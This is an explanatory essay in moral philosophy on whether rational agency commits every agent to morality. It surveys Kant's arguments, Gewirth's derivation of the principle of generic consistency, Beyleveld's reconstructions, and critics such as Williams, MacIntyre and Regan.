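# Does rational agency commit every agent to morality? Gewirth, Nagel and related arguments

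## What would it mean for agency itself to commit an agent to morality?

Several moral philosophers have argued that morality follows from agency. On their view, anyone who does things for reasons is already committed to respecting others who do the same, and she contradicts herself if she refuses. The best-known recent versions come from the American philosophers Alan Gewirth, Thomas Nagel and Christine Korsgaard. All three work in a tradition that starts with Immanuel Kant (1724–1804). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, Kant took the supreme principle of morality to be a principle of rationality that every rational agent must follow, whatever she desires. If an argument of this kind succeeds, a person who acts immorally makes a mistake in her reasoning, and someone could in principle point it out to her without relying on any moral belief.

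Such an argument has to reach the amoralist, who acts and reasons competently but gives moral considerations no weight. She knows what other people call wrong but asks why it should matter to her. Kant describes a similar character in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788). An acquaintance recommends a steward to manage your affairs, describing him as prudent, tireless in pursuing his own interest, cultivated, even generous to the needy, and willing to spend other people's money as if it were his own whenever he can get away with it. Kant expects you to conclude that the acquaintance is joking or has gone mad. Yet the steward is good at getting what he wants, and it is not obvious what error he has made.

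You might try to talk him out of it by appealing to sympathy and describing the hardship he will cause. That works if he minds, but Kant points out that only some people have a sympathetic disposition, and nobody can assume that every rational being does. Threatening him with a bad conscience works no better, since a man must be "at least half honest" before the thought of having cheated can torment him.

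You might tell him instead that his society forbids embezzlement. He can fairly ask what authority that rule has over him, since the Nuremberg laws of Nazi Germany were also a society's rules. Bernard Williams (1929–2003), an English critic of moral theory, emphasized this problem of authority. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) presents it, if a society's moral language has no jurisdiction over other societies, it becomes hard to say how it gets jurisdiction within its own.

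Self-interest, which the steward does care about, gives him a reason to be honest when he might get caught and lose his position. But he steals only when he can do it safely, and then that reason no longer applies. In Kant's phrase, prudence "only advises", while morality commands. All these appeals depend on something the steward may lack or stop caring about. The arguments from agency try to rely only on the fact that he acts.

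### Ends, means and two kinds of "ought"

An agent, in this literature, is a being that voluntarily does things for purposes it has chosen. In *Transcendental Arguments for a Categorical Imperative as Arguments from Agential Self-Understanding*, a defence of Gewirth's method, Deryck Beyleveld adds that agents can do this because they can reason and understand, and that only agents can intelligibly give or receive advice about what to do. Taking a tablet to stop sneezing is an action in this sense, but the sneezing itself is not. A reason for action is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something; here, the sneezing is the agent's reason for taking the tablet.

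Instrumental rationality is skill in choosing means to whatever ends one has. Beyleveld, in *Korsgaard v Gewirth on Universalisation*, states its governing principle as the requirement that if doing X is necessary for an agent to achieve E, then she ought to do X or give up pursuing E. Someone who has resolved to run a marathon and refuses to train is being irrational, but she can correct this by training or by giving up the marathon, and the principle does not require one rather than the other.

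Kant called requirements of this sort hypothetical imperatives. They apply to a person because she wills some end, which means she has committed herself to it and doesn't merely want it. Kant thought that all human beings by nature will their own happiness, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Kant explains that happiness is too indeterminate to support a universal requirement. It yields counsels, such as saving for the future and looking after one's health, that some people are happy without following. A categorical imperative would apply to a person simply because she has a rational will, whatever her ends, so she could not escape it by changing her mind about what she wants.

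Kant and David Hume (1711–1776) disagree about whether any such imperative exists. For Hume, reason is a "slave" to the passions. We use it to find out what is true and what leads to what, but our ends come from desire. The steward can learn through reason that the auditor comes in June, but reason doesn't require him to be honest in May unless something he already wants depends on it. On this view every requirement on action is ultimately hypothetical, and an agent with no concern for others makes no mistake by ignoring them. Williams was closer to Hume than to Kant here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on him cites the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who finds in his work the idea that rationality leaves much about how to live undecided, and that this is a kind of freedom.

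Kant claimed that the moral law holds for every being with reason and a will, including God and any rational beings who aren't human. Humans experience the law as an "ought" because they have desires that conflict with it. A perfect will like God's has no such desires, so it doesn't need to be commanded. Because the law is supposed to hold for all rational beings, an argument for it can't rely on human nature, upbringing or affection, which some rational being might lack.

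### How a transcendental argument works

Philosophers use the term "transcendental argument" for an argument that starts from so little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments* gives the form: X is a necessary condition for the possibility of Y; Y is the case; therefore X. Y has to be something that the doubter already grants, usually about her own mind or activity, and X is what she doubts.

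Kant's own example from outside ethics is his "Refutation of Idealism", which he aimed at someone who admits that she has thoughts and sensations but doubts that anything exists outside her mind. She is aware that her mental states come in an order, say a pleasure and then a pain. Kant reasons that to be aware of that order, she must be aware of something that lasted from the earlier state to the later one. It cannot be her self, because introspection reveals no lasting self, only a stream of states. It cannot be her impressions either, because they come and go. So it must be an object in the world outside her. If the reasoning holds, her inner life, which she took to be safe from doubt, depends on her experience of the outer world she was doubting.

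The necessity in such an argument cannot be merely causal. Telling this doubter that vision requires light of certain wavelengths would not help, because she doubts physics too. And the argument cannot persuade someone who rejects logic or grants no starting point.

In 1968 the philosopher Barry Stroud raised what became the standard objection, that experience or language may require only that we believe in objects outside the mind, and this belief could still be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that moral philosophers have worried less about this because many of them never thought that values exist independently of us, and they may want to show only what an agent must accept. Philosophers still disagree about whether a belief every agent must hold must also be true.

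In the moral version, action takes the place of experience. Even an amoralist who feels no sympathy can hardly say, while working out what to do, that she does nothing for reasons. If acting requires her to accept some principle, she contradicts her own standpoint as an agent by rejecting it. According to Beyleveld, an agent who denies that she ought to comply with such a principle implies that she is not an agent. She also implies that she is one, because making any claim about what she may or ought to do presupposes that she is an agent. Gewirth calls a judgement that an agent must accept on these grounds "dialectically necessary".

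### Kant's two attempts

Kant first tried to establish the moral law in the third part of the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He began from the claim that a rational will can act only "under the idea of freedom". When an agent deliberates, she has to treat the decision as hers to settle by reasoning, and cannot wait to see what her psychology will produce. This is so even if she is a convinced determinist or has no feeling of freedom. For practical purposes, then, she must hold herself to whatever principles would bind a will that really was free.

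The next step is to identify those principles. A will is a kind of cause, since to will is to bring about an action, and causes work according to laws. A will governed by a law of nature would not be free, so a free will must work by a law it gives itself. Without anything that desire might contribute, this law has only the form of a law, which is that it holds for every rational will. Kant identified this with the categorical imperative: act only on a maxim, or personal policy, that you could at the same time will as a universal law.

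The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Kant finds two gaps in this argument, and both seem real. First, a will might conform to whatever laws hold for all rational wills without having to test its policies by imagining everyone adopting them, which is a much more specific demand. Second, it is unclear why a will free from outside compulsion could not follow only instrumental principles. The steward would have such a will, since he deliberates, decides for himself and takes efficient means to his ends. Kant was also dissatisfied with the argument, but because it does not prove that we are free.

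Three years later, in *The Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant seems to have reversed the argument. He now called consciousness of the moral law a "fact of reason", which "forces itself on us" and cannot be derived from anything prior, such as an awareness of freedom. Instead, freedom follows from it. He illustrates this with two cases. A man says that his lust is irresistible, but if a gallows stood outside the house where he meant to satisfy it, he would find that he could resist. Suppose instead that his sovereign ordered him, on pain of the same death, to give false testimony against an honourable man. He might not dare to say that he would refuse, but he must admit that he could, and he knows that he could because he knows that he ought to. The first case shows only that his love of life can outweigh his lust, while in the second he sees that he could act against all his inclinations,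 even his love of life.

To many readers this looks like giving up. Kleingeld (2010), in *Moral consciousness and the 'fact of reason'*, notes that critics have called the move foot-stamping and moralistic bluster, and the amoralist would agree, since she reports no such consciousness. Kleingeld offers a more sympathetic reading, on which reason itself produces this fact in anyone who deliberates, since the Latin *factum* can mean a deed as well as a fact. The argument does not start from a moral premise. An agent who asks why she should act in a certain way soon asks whether her end is worth pursuing and, if she pushes far enough, whether to act on her inclinations at all. That last question presupposes a standard that does not come from inclination, which Kant calls the moral law.

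This argument is much better than the one the critics attack, but the amoralist need not follow it to its conclusion. People usually judge one end by others that they hold. A man who wonders whether his ambition is worth it may be weighing it against his love of a quiet life, which is also an inclination. Kleingeld says that serious agents will go on to question all their inclinations together. Perhaps they will, but a Humean will reply that nobody can do this, because with every inclination set aside there is nothing left to judge by. Showing that this reply is wrong would take further argument.

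Scholars also dispute whether Kant changed his mind at all. Ware, in *Kant's deductions of morality and freedom*, denies that he did, arguing that the *Groundwork* already relied on a moral conception of the "intelligible world", the order to which we belong as rational beings. Beyleveld also denies it, but for nearly the opposite reason. He thinks that in both books Kant justifies the moral law by showing that an agent who rejects it misunderstands what it is to be an agent. If Ware is right, an amoralist can reject both arguments at the outset, but if Beyleveld is right, she has to grant their starting point.

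### Three tests and four results

Kant's difficulties suggest three requirements for any argument from agency. It must start from something no agent can deny, even one with no sympathy and very strange purposes. Each step must follow from the earlier ones without adding a moral assumption. The conclusion must require regard for others.

The last requirement matters because an argument might prove that every agent must value her own freedom without showing that she must value anyone else's. An egoist who protected her own freedom and violated everyone else's would then be consistent. Beyleveld finds the step from oneself to others in Kant's own reasoning. Kant says that each human being necessarily thinks of her own existence as an end in itself, not merely as a means to other things. He adds that every other rational being thinks of its existence in the same way and on the same ground, and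 concludes that each must treat humanity as an end in everyone. The first claim concerns only how I must regard myself. The argument reaches morality only by extending that claim to other people, and much of the later controversy is about whether this step is valid.

An argument that passed all three tests might still show only that an agent is committed to morality, not that she recognises the commitment or that recognising it would move her. Accepting the axioms of arithmetic, for example, commits a person to there being no largest prime number, even if she has never thought about primes. Richard Hare tied recognition and motivation closely together. On his theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a moral commitment motivates anyone who really has it, so someone who seems to accept a moral "ought" but acts on a conflicting motive is either irrational or never fully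 accepted it. Others have thought that a person can easily recognise a commitment without being moved by it. Millard Shumaker objected to Gewirth in 1979 that the "pain of contradiction" need not deter anyone, and concluded that Gewirth's argument therefore gives an agent no categorical reason to comply.

Beyleveld replies that the objection mistakes the argument's purpose. Saying that an agent must accept a principle means that she contradicts herself if she doesn't, and people do contradict themselves. Someone who implicitly denies that she is an agent is still one. Robert Nozick made fun of the hope that an argument could do more than show a contradiction, imagining arguments so powerful that a person who refuses the conclusion dies.

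The last possible result is that the agent acts as morality requires. Recognizing the requirement does not guarantee this either. In Kant's example, a man whose sovereign orders him to give false testimony on pain of death knows that he ought to refuse and that he can, but he will not say whether he would.

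## How does Gewirth argue from acting for a purpose to respecting everyone's rights?

Alan Gewirth (1912–2004), who taught philosophy at the University of Chicago, tried to show, without assuming any moral premise, that even an amoralist is committed to morality. He published his argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978) and defended it for the rest of his career. It starts from the fact that someone acts for a purpose and ends with the claim that she must accept that all agents have rights to freedom and well-being.

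The purpose can be a bad one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* mentions a burglar, and in a burglar's mouth the whole argument would go roughly like this:

1. I am breaking into this house to get the jewellery.
2. The jewellery is worth getting.
3. Whatever I am after, I need freedom and well-being to get it, so these are necessary goods for me.
4. I must have freedom and well-being.
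5. Other people ought not to take them away from me or interfere with them.
6. I have a right to them.
7. I have that right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
8. So every agent with purposes has it, including the woman asleep upstairs.

Gewirth claims that each of these statements commits the burglar to the next, even though no burglar talks this way. He also claims that the burglar cannot take back the first statement while he is climbing through the window.

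### Why the burglar has to speak for himself

Hume is usually credited with the rule that no "ought" follows from an "is". The burglar has a purpose and needs certain things to achieve it, but those facts don't imply that anyone ought to let him have those things. Gewirth tries to avoid breaking the rule by reasoning from judgements that the burglar himself makes when he acts.

Bielby (2008), in *Gewirth's Theory of Agency Rights*, shows that the first step depends on the agent's own point of view. An onlooker can say "that man is breaking in to get the jewellery" without judging the jewellery worth getting, and she may think the burglary contemptible. But the burglar has chosen the goal and is taking trouble over it, so he can't act without judging, from his side, that it is worth pursuing.

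Gewirth calls his method "dialectical" because it starts from what someone thinks or claims. Many ordinary arguments do this too, such as showing a Christian what follows from the Sermon on the Mount, but they only work on people who hold the belief in question. Gewirth's method is dialectically *necessary* because it uses only judgements that no agent can avoid making. In *Williams' False Dilemma*, Beyleveld turns this into a strict rule that the agent may and must accept a principle only if she would otherwise fail to understand what it is for her to be an agent. The argument therefore can't use either concern for other people or a policy of looking after oneself first as a premise.

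### Freedom and well-being

According to Gewirth, every action is voluntary and purposive. It is voluntary because the agent controls what she does by her own unforced and informed choice, and purposive because she does it to achieve something she regards as good. "Good" here means only "worth pursuing", by whatever standard she uses. In *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights*, a retelling of Gewirth for non-philosophers, White points out that people take a second bowl of ice cream while thinking they would be better off without it, and cheat on their taxes while thinking it wrong. They still consider the ice cream or the money worth the effort.

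Gewirth thinks that some conditions matter to anyone who wants to succeed at anything, even though a mountaineer and a tomato grower otherwise need different things. He groups these conditions into freedom and well-being, which match the two features of action. Freedom is the ability to control one's behaviour by one's own choice. An agent can lose it through violence, coercion, deception, addiction or compulsion. Well-being consists of the abilities and resources that she needs to achieve her purposes, and it has three levels. The examples of each level below come from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bielby, and Beyleveld's *The Principle of Generic Consistency as the Supreme Principle of Human Rights* (2011).

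| Level of well-being | What it does for the agent | Examples | How others can damage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Makes action possible at all | Life, health, mental equilibrium, food, shelter | Killing, starving or torturing her |
| Nonsubtractive | Keeps her present abilities from shrinking | Accurate information, safe working conditions, promises she can rely on | Theft, lies, slander, broken promises |
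| Additive | Lets her abilities grow | Education, income, self-esteem, courage | Humiliation, discrimination, keeping her out of school |

These goods take different forms for different agents. Beyleveld observes in *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld?* that peanuts are healthy food for most people but can kill someone with an allergy, and that an agent with a different biology might not need our kind of air. The derivation requires only that every agent has some needs of this general sort, though this is open to question for an agent that nothing could harm.

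Agents may not have to value freedom and well-being in general, rather than just the parts their own projects require. Regan (1999), in *Gewirth on Necessary Goods*, imagines a man called Zeke whose sole purpose is to glorify the god Baal by performing the proper rituals. Zeke doesn't need the freedom to worship Marduk, and he may not even need the freedom to choose Baal. If Baal cares only that certain bodies make certain movements at certain times, Zeke will be content for the high priests to move his body through electrodes in his brain. He might even prefer this, since weakness of will could keep him from performing the rituals if he were free. If he wants to worship Baal only for as long as he happens to be alive, he doesn't need to value staying alive.

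Defenders of Gewirth have two replies. Beyleveld, as Regan reports him, treats freedom as a single general capacity, so that whatever freedom Zeke needs to worship Baal would serve equally well for worshipping Marduk. This is somewhat plausible for the inner capacity to choose, but much less so for freedom from interference by others, because a law can allow you to paint your house blue and forbid you to paint it orange. Bauhn (2024) argues in *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* that a prudent agent knows her purposes may change and wants to be able to pursue the later ones too, so she has reason to think of herself as an agent in general and to protect what any agent needs.

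Bauhn's point applies to most people, and probably to the burglar, who will want other things when he is sixty. It doesn't obviously apply to Zeke, who would regard a future self devoted to Marduk as a disaster and might sensibly want that self to be powerless. Gewirth's argument is supposed to hold for every agent, including Zeke, so it seems to need either an assumption that agents care about their future purposes, whatever those turn out to be, or a shorter list of necessary goods.

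### From "I must have these" to "I have a right to them"

Suppose the burglar accepts that he must have freedom and well-being. Gewirth insists that this "must" is a demand the burglar makes for himself, not just a remark about means and ends that an indifferent observer could make. In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, Gewirth then supposes that the burglar denies having a right to freedom and well-being, and derives a contradiction from that denial.

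If the burglar had a right to freedom and well-being, other people would have a duty not to interfere with them. So if he denies the right, he has to deny the duty too. But then other people may interfere, and it is permissible for him to end up without freedom and well-being. This contradicts his earlier claim that he must have them. He can't give up that claim while he goes on acting, so he has to give up his denial of the right.

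White gives an everyday version of the argument, in which someone is trying to stop you breathing and you ask whether it is all right to resist. If you say no, you are also saying that the other person is entitled to succeed. White thinks you cannot say this as long as you want to go on doing anything.

Gewirth calls the resulting right "prudential" because it is justified by the claimant's own needs as an agent, rather than by law, as a legal right is, or by morality, as a moral right is. The agent addresses the claim to other people, but he doesn't appeal to their interests or to any rule they accept, and he need not expect them to comply. Gewirth compares him to a slave who claims freedom from a master without supposing that the master will recognise the claim.

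At this point in the argument, nobody else has any rights that the agent must respect. White illustrates this with a case in which you will freeze to death unless you take his coat, and killing him without warning is your best way of getting it. Going only by what you have accepted so far, you would be obliged to try to kill him.

An amoralist might object that she has no use for words like "ought" and "right", so she neither asserts nor denies that others ought to leave her alone. Gewirth raises this objection himself in *Reason and Morality* and concedes that it would be conclusive if an amoralist really could do without such words. He argues that she can't. Suppose that she is in a burning house and can save her life only by climbing out of the window. She will accept that she ought to climb out, because she is committed to staying alive. Then she must accept that she ought to be free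 to climb out, and so that other people ought not to stop her. Since her only reason for climbing out is to save her life, she must also accept that other people ought not to interfere with her life. She is now making "ought" demands on others without relying on any moral belief.

Critics have attacked this part of the derivation heavily, because a person can need something desperately without anyone owing it to her.

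### From my right to everyone's

Gewirth next relies on the logical principle that if a quality is enough to give one thing a property, then anything else with that quality has the property too. So if being an agent is enough to give the burglar his right, it is enough to give the woman upstairs hers. Bernard Williams thought Gewirth's argument failed, but *Williams' False Dilemma* quotes him as calling this inference "certainly sound".

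The burglar could object that something other than agency gives him the right, such as being unusually clever or, in Bielby's example, having blue eyes. Gewirth answers with the argument from the sufficiency of agency. If the burglar has the right only because his eyes are blue, he must admit that he would not have it if they were brown. But he would still be an agent with brown eyes, and the previous stage was supposed to show that no agent can deny having the right without contradiction. The same argument applies to race, merit, profession and anything else an agent might lack. It also applies to being better at acting than other people. Gewirth grants that people differ in their practical abilities, but he says that the ground of the right is being an agent with purposes, and that this is "an absolute quality, not varying in degree".

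This proof depends on the earlier conclusion that the burglar *must* claim a right. If he merely happened to claim one, he could base it on his blue eyes and stay consistent, since he could say that he would have no such right if his eyes were brown. So any weakness in the argument for that earlier conclusion also weakens this proof.

The burglar might also base his right on a feature he could not lack, that of being this particular agent, the one whose purposes are at stake. Beyleveld, who traces this objection to the philosopher James Scheuermann, replies that the burglar cannot be this particular agent without being an agent, with the capacities for reasoning, valuing and choosing that all agents share, and that he has to regard these capacities as the ground of his right. The reply shows that being an agent is part of being him, but it is less clear that it shows this part is what gives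 him the right, which is what the objector doubted. Beyleveld thinks it does, because on his reading the burglar's claim comes from understanding what it is to be an agent, and not from wanting his own purposes to succeed.

If the argument holds, the burglar must accept that the woman upstairs has a right to her freedom and well-being. Theft damages her nonsubtractive well-being, so by taking the jewellery he denies her something that he must claim for himself. He can't defend the theft by appealing to his own right, because that right covers only what an agent needs whatever his purpose. He could give up the purpose of getting this jewellery and still need freedom and well-being.

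### What the argument concludes

Gewirth calls the result the principle of generic consistency, or PGC. It requires every agent to "act in accord with the generic rights of your recipients" as well as the agent's own. Recipients are the people an action affects. Generic rights are rights to freedom and well-being, and they are "generic" because they correspond to the features that all action has.

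Strictly, Gewirth has argued only that every agent must accept that agents have these rights, or contradict herself, not that they actually have them. That leaves Stroud's gap between what we must believe and what is true, but Gewirth thinks the gap makes no practical difference. He says that a rational agent ought to do what she is justified in thinking she ought to do, and that this is what she logically must accept that she ought to do.

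This seems reasonable for someone deciding how to act. She can deliberate only as an agent, so a principle she must accept as an agent is as well supported as any practical principle could be. Gewirth did not design his method to establish whether rights exist independently of what agents think, and it leaves that question open.

### Beyleveld's reconstructions

When Beyleveld first read *Reason and Morality*, he thought the argument mainly needed a clearer layout. He supplied one in *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality* (1991), for which Gewirth wrote an approving foreword. His version follows an agent called Agnes through three stages. In stage I, she must accept that she ought to defend her freedom and well-being, which Beyleveld together calls the generic conditions of her agency. In stage II, she must hold that she has a right to those conditions, and in stage III, that all other agents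 have the same right.

Beyleveld follows Gewirth's order but is more careful about what Agnes accepts at the start. She must accept only that she ought to defend the conditions of her agency *unless she is willing to suffer general damage to her ability to act*. She need not think that her agency is precious, or even that she should preserve it. A woman who has decided to die can neglect her health without contradicting herself, provided that she understands what this will do to her ability to act. The same qualification applies to the rights. Other people must not damage Agnes's freedom and well-being against her will, but she can release them from that duty, as a patient does when she lets a surgeon cut her open.

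In Stage II, Beyleveld has Agnes claim positive rights, meaning rights to assistance, along with negative rights against interference. If she can't keep food or shelter by her own efforts and nobody helps her, she loses a condition of her agency, just as she would if someone had taken it.

In *Gewirth versus Kant on Kant's Maxim of Reason* Beyleveld compresses all this into three premises:

- Every agent must accept the principle of hypothetical imperatives: take the necessary means or give up the end.
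- There are generic conditions of agency.
- Whatever an agent must accept simply in order to understand herself as an agent is universal.

Agnes can escape a need that attaches to one purpose by giving up that purpose, but she can escape a need that attaches to every purpose only by accepting damage to her general ability to act. The result of stage I therefore follows from the first two premises: she ought to defend the generic conditions of her agency unless she is willing to suffer such damage. By the same reasoning, another agent, Brian, must accept that he ought to defend his. The premise about universality then makes each principle a standard for both of them. Agnes must treat "Brian ought to defend his generic conditions, unless he is willing to lose them" as a rule that her own actions must fit, and Brian must do the same for her. Beyleveld says that if all agents must do this for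 one another, they must all accept the PGC.

This version no longer needs a separate argument that Agnes has a prudential right, but it depends heavily on what "universal" means. It could mean that every agent must accept the principle about herself or, much more strongly, that every agent must accept what every other agent must accept about herself. The weaker sense doesn't imply the stronger one. Every chess player must try to win her own game, for instance, but nobody infers that she must help her opponent to win. Beyleveld knows that he needs the stronger sense and relies on the argument from the sufficiency of agency to get it, so the short version fails if that argument does.

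Beyleveld has a fallback argument in case the universality premise is false. Someone who already believes that all agents deserve equal concern and respect must give Brian's needs the same standing as her own, and Beyleveld argues that this commits her to the PGC. The argument would also commit to the PGC any government that accepts the equal dignity and rights proclaimed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. But an amoralist has no such belief, so the argument does not apply to her.

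### What the PGC demands

An agent who accepts the PGC must not coerce, deceive, rob or injure other agents against their will. On Beyleveld's reading, the PGC allows her to maim or kill herself as long as she does not disproportionately damage the agency of others against their will. Kant held that a person may do this only to prevent comparable harm.

She must also help others. In an example of Gewirth's, quoted by Bauhn (2011) in *The Extension and Limits of the Duty to Rescue*, a strong swimmer called Carr is sunbathing on a deserted beach beside his motorboat. Davis is drowning a few yards out and shouts for help. Carr could swim to him or throw him a rope, but he can't be bothered, and Davis drowns. According to Gewirth, Carr had a duty to act, because Davis faced the loss of his basic well-being and Carr could have prevented it "with no comparable cost to himself".

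Carr would have risked nothing, so the example does not settle how much a rescuer must give up. If "comparable" meant "equal", a rescuer would have to accept anything short of death, including paralysis, to save a stranger's life. Bauhn thinks that is too much to require. In his view, a rescuer need not accept the total and permanent loss of a basic capacity such as sight, hearing or the use of her limbs, but she must accept limited and temporary losses. An opera singer, for example, can't leave a man to drown just because she might catch a cold and miss some performances. When a rescuer can't tell how long a loss would last, Bauhn leaves the decision to her. People with special responsibilities, such as parents and bodyguards, may have to risk more.

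Rights can also conflict, and Gewirth has three ways of settling these conflicts. People who violate the rights of others may have their own rights restricted, so a householder may use force against a burglar, but no more than she needs to protect her rights. Where nobody is an aggressor, the good that matters more for action takes priority, so a person must ruin her clothes to save a drowning child, and Gewirth thinks that a state may tax the wealthy to pay for healthcare and schooling for the poor. Officials may also restrict people's freedom when institutions that the PGC requires depend on such restrictions, as a judge does when she sends a murderer to prison.

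Gewirth holds that a few rights are absolute. He imagines terrorists who threaten to use nuclear weapons on a city unless a man called Abrams tortures his own mother to death. Gewirth says that Abrams must refuse. If the terrorists then destroy the city, Gewirth argues, they are responsible for the deaths because their free decision to detonate the weapons came between Abrams's refusal and the deaths.

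## Does needing freedom and well-being entitle an agent to claim a right to them?

According to Beyleveld, most of Gewirth's critics accept that an agent would be irrational not to protect the freedom and well-being she needs for whatever she wants to do. They object to the next step, where the agent says that other people ought not to take these things away and that she has a right to them. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Williams (1985) discusses a simplified version of the argument, which he says Gewirth's work suggests, and places the mistake at this step. He grants the later step from the agent's own right to everyone's, so his dispute with Gewirth is about whether an agent has to claim a right at all.

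### Are there rights without rules?

The Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre objected that needing something is different from having a right to it. If I have a right to something, others ought not to stop me from having it, whether or not it is good for me, but nothing follows about what others ought to do if I merely need it. MacIntyre also thought that claiming a right makes sense only in a society whose rules create rights, just as presenting a cheque makes sense only where there is money. Not every society has had such rules, so on his view claiming rights can't be part of what it is to be an agent. As evidence, he says in a passage printed in Church Life Journal's *The Fractured Metaphysics of Protests* that no ancient or medieval language had an expression for "a right" until near the end of the Middle Ages.

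Gewirth replied to a similar objection from the philosopher Martin Golding by pointing out that people often claim rights against those who share no rules with them, as black South Africans did against the defenders of apartheid. In *A Brief Rejoinder* (1985), he replied to MacIntyre that the claims rest on the needs of action, so the "must" in them belongs to the ordinary language people use to demand things. He denied that only members of a modern individualistic society would make such claims, since anyone who acts wants to achieve her purposes. In *Rights and Virtues* (1984), he also criticised MacIntyre's alternative, an ethics of virtues rooted in practices and traditions. He argued that practices and traditions can be morally good or bad, and that the content of virtues is justified only if it is based on human rights.

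Gewirth's argument about language is stronger than MacIntyre's. A slave without a word for "a right" could still tell his master "you must not do this to me", and Gewirth could start from that. But slaves and the opponents of apartheid usually appealed to justice. Their example shows that people can claim rights without agreed rules, but not that need alone justifies the claim. MacIntyre's distinction between needing something and being owed it doesn't depend on the history of the word "right".

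### Opposing someone and forbidding her

Suppose two soldiers from opposing armies, Albert and Brenda (the names are from Beyleveld's reply to Williams), meet in a wood. Each has a rifle, and neither can get away. Albert has to stop Brenda from shooting him, because if she does he will lose his life and with it any chance of achieving his purposes. Yet he might well say that Brenda ought to shoot, as he would in her place, without being confused or wanting to die. He can accept "I must stop her" and still reject "she ought not to shoot", because the first is about what he should do and the second is about what she should do.

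Gewirth thinks he can't. According to *Williams' False Dilemma*, Gewirth's main argument relies on the principle that anyone who thinks he ought to do something must think, by the same standard, that he ought to have the means of doing it. Albert thinks he ought to stay alive, and he can't unless Brenda holds her fire, so he must think she ought to hold her fire. But the standard here is what serves Albert's purposes. By that standard Brenda ought not to shoot, just as a runner's rivals ought to slow down by the standard of what would help her win. It doesn't follow that the rivals have any reason to slow down.

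Richard Hare objected that if I say other people "prudentially" ought to do something, I must mean that it is in their interest, not mine. As Bauhn reports, Gewirth answered that Hare had misplaced the word "prudentially", which applies to the agent's reason for speaking. The agent says that other people ought to leave him alone, and he says it out of concern for his own purposes. Gewirth also distinguishes prescribing *to* people from prescribing *for* them. A customer who orders coffee prescribes for the waiter, because the waiter accepts an arrangement in which customers give orders. When Albert demands that Brenda leave him alone, he only prescribes to her, since he doesn't assume that she accepts his demand.

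This makes "Brenda ought not to shoot me" ambiguous. It may mean that Albert's purposes require her not to shoot. Albert must accept that, but generalising it shows only that Brenda's purposes require *him* not to shoot, and he can agree with this and still shoot her. Or it may mean that Brenda has a reason not to shoot, or would do wrong by shooting. If Albert had to accept that merely because he is an agent, he would also have to admit that he has the same reason not to shoot her, and Gewirth's argument would succeed. But Albert's need to stay alive doesn't force him to accept the second meaning.

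Gewirth tries to get further by arguing that Albert must regard Brenda's restraint as owed to him, because he can't go on being an agent unless she holds her fire. If she owes him restraint, he has a right to it. But Albert's need explains only why her restraint would benefit him. He could admit that she owes him nothing and be just as determined to stop her. The title of Matthew Kramer and Nigel Simmonds's 1996 critique of Gewirth, *Reason Without Reasons*, fits this case. Albert reasons correctly about what he needs, but his reasoning gives Brenda no reason to spare him.

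### Parallel reasons and shared reasons

Williams makes much the same point with two agents, A and B. A prescribes that others not interfere with his freedom, which is reasonable for him as a rational agent. He must then admit that it is reasonable for B to prescribe the same for her own freedom. But admitting that B's prescription is as rational as his own doesn't commit him to thinking it would be rational for either of them to obey the other. When A thinks about what B should do, he is working out what he would do in her position, and he may conclude that she should interfere with him.

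Beyleveld describes reasons like these as parallel. When two people bid for the same painting, each has a reason to buy it, but neither has any reason to help the other buy it. Two people carrying a piano downstairs, by contrast, share a reason not to drop it. Universalisation shows that if a need of mine gives me a reason to act, a similar need of yours gives you one. Morality also requires that your need give *me* a reason to act.

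The philosopher James Sterba complained that Gewirth's agent never points to anything that another agent has to recognise as binding. Regan, who rejects Gewirth's argument on other grounds, thinks this complaint misses the argument's structure, in which "there is nothing which binds all agents, though all are bound." Albert's own commitments are supposed to make him recognise Brenda's rights, and hers are supposed to make her recognise his. On this reading, Gewirth need not show that Albert's demand gives Brenda a reason to comply.

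This is a fair account of what Gewirth was attempting, and it means he doesn't have to show that Albert's demand binds Brenda. He still has to show that Albert's commitment to his own purposes extends to her needs. Regan says there is an issue about whether it does. The case in the wood suggests that it doesn't, since Albert can be wholly committed to what his purposes require and still have no reason to spare her.

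Beyleveld replies in *Williams' False Dilemma* that Williams refuted an argument Gewirth never made. He concedes that the objection would succeed if Albert's reason for defending himself were that he wants to live, because Albert need not want Brenda to live. But he thinks that Albert's and Brenda's commitments to defending themselves come from the same understanding of what it is to be an agent, and concludes that they have the same reason and not merely parallel ones.

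He then builds what he calls the argument for dialectically necessary mutual recognition, which goes roughly like this:

1. Albert must accept that he ought to defend the conditions of his agency, unless he is willing to lose them. So his own will has the final say over what he ought to do with his person.
2. He must accept this simply because he is an agent, so he must regard agency as what gives his will this authority.
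3. Brenda is an agent too, so he must accept that her will has the same authority over her person.
4. If he interfered with her against her will, he would be putting his will above hers in a matter where he has accepted that hers is supreme.
5. So he must accept that he ought not to interfere.

Beyleveld considers whether Albert could avoid this conclusion by appealing to the principle that nobody ought to do the impossible. If an earthquake left Brenda unable to defend herself, it would no longer be true that she ought to. Albert might say the same about his bullet, that once he has fired, there is nothing left that she ought to do. Beyleveld answers that nobody chooses an earthquake, whereas Albert would be making Brenda's authority over herself depend on his will, after accepting that it depends on hers alone.

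A more serious weakness is the argument's use of the word "authority". At the first step, Albert accepts only that his own will settles whether *he* ought to go on defending himself. The matching claim about Brenda is that she alone decides whether to fight on or give up. Albert can accept this and keep shooting, because he isn't obliged to let her win just because that decision is hers. For the fourth step to work, her authority must also cover what other people may do to her, but that would already be a right. The same problem affects Beyleveld's claim that the two soldiers have the same reason. Perhaps each must defend himself or herself because each is an agent, but that still commits each soldier only to self-defence.

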